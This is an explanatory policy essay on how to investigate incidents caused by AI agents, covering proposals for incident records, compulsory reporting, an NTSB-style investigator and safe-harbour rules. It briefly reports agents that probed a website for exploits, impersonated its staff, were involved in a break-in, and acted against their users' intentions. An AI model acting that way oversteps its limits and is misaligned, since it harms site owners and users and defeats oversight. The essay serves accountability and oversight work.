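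*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* is a report by the research group Epoch AI, whose website was the target. It describes three events in October 2026 involving a company called Trajectory Labs. During an outside evaluation of how AI agents behave, agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data.

In both cases, the incident happened during testing by an organisation other than the model's developer. A law that gives investigators power only over developers would not cover the people who set up the test, kept the logs and decided when to stop. Voluntary reports can't show how common such events are, because they come only from organisations that noticed something and chose to publish it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 with help from four developers, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents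 deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### Proposals for an investigator

METR proposes that developers keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. This could start immediately because it needs no new law, but developers could refuse.

GovAI wants governments to make more of this compulsory. Its seven recommendations are to:

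- extend reporting duties to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out legal protection for early and candid reports;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

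The third and the last would fill gaps in the European rules, which don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons. OpenAI notified the EU about the July incident, but that didn't give other developers a right to learn what had gone wrong. The duty to preserve data should probably come first, because a government can appoint investigators months after an incident, but they can't recover logs that a company has deleted.

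Arnold and Llerena go further and call for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, they would require a clear trigger for opening an investigation, limit each investigation to the incident that prompted it, and legally protect some confidential information. One agency would have priority so that a company didn't face several investigations of the same facts.

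The body's budget would have to cover computing as well as staff. At the price of the July inquiry, the Chemical Safety Board's entire annual budget of $14 million would pay for the AI analysis of 35 such incidents and leave nothing for salaries. The body would also need models from more than one developer, so that it didn't have to use a company's model to evaluate other copies of the same model. Like England's hospital investigator, it would have to choose a few cases from many.

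Congress has considered related powers. Reuters (2026) reported two proposals in the week after OpenAI's disclosure. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. According to its sponsor, Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require independent audits. Halting or auditing a model is different from finding out why an accident happened, and an auditor who had approved a model would be a poor choice to investigate its failure.

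Congress can also investigate incidents itself. *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter from the consumer group Public Citizen, urged it to do so. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. A committee can put executives under oath, but it doesn't have the staff to trace 70,000 messages to the agents that wrote them.

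### Candour and accountability

GovAI's proposal for legal protection, often called a safe harbour, addresses the incentive to hide incidents. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that outsiders have a 1 in 5 chance of uncovering if it goes unreported, and the fine is $10 million whether or not the company reports it. Hiding the incident costs $2 million on average, while reporting it costs $10 million. A regulator could make reporting cheaper than hiding by cutting the fine for prompt reports below $2 million, or by raising the fine for concealment above $50 million. California's limit of $1 million per violation rules out the second approach there. Better tracing of agents would also help by making concealment less likely to work.

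A safe harbour is easier to justify for a near miss than for an incident that caused harm, because a near miss has no victim who loses out when the fine is waived. American aviation makes a similar distinction for pilots who report mistakes to NASA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats who receives reports and whether reporting is compulsory as separate choices. A government could therefore require serious incidents to be reported to a regulator, and let an agency with no power to punish collect reports of near misses.

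The victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may need compensation, so protection from fines need not include protection from lawsuits. Lawmakers could borrow the NTSB's rule, which keeps its reports out of suits for damages but lets victims use the factual evidence. In an AI case, the court could see the logs but not an engineer's interview with the investigators.

That division suits AI fairly well. Logs contain much of the evidence a victim needs about the agents' actions, and they don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Investigators rely more on candour to understand human decisions, such as why staff on call let the test continue in June. A victim couldn't use an engineer's interview about that decision to prove negligence, but without protection the engineer might never have spoken frankly. Developers who delete logs or lie to investigators should lose the protection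 altogether, since it exists to obtain the evidence they have withheld.
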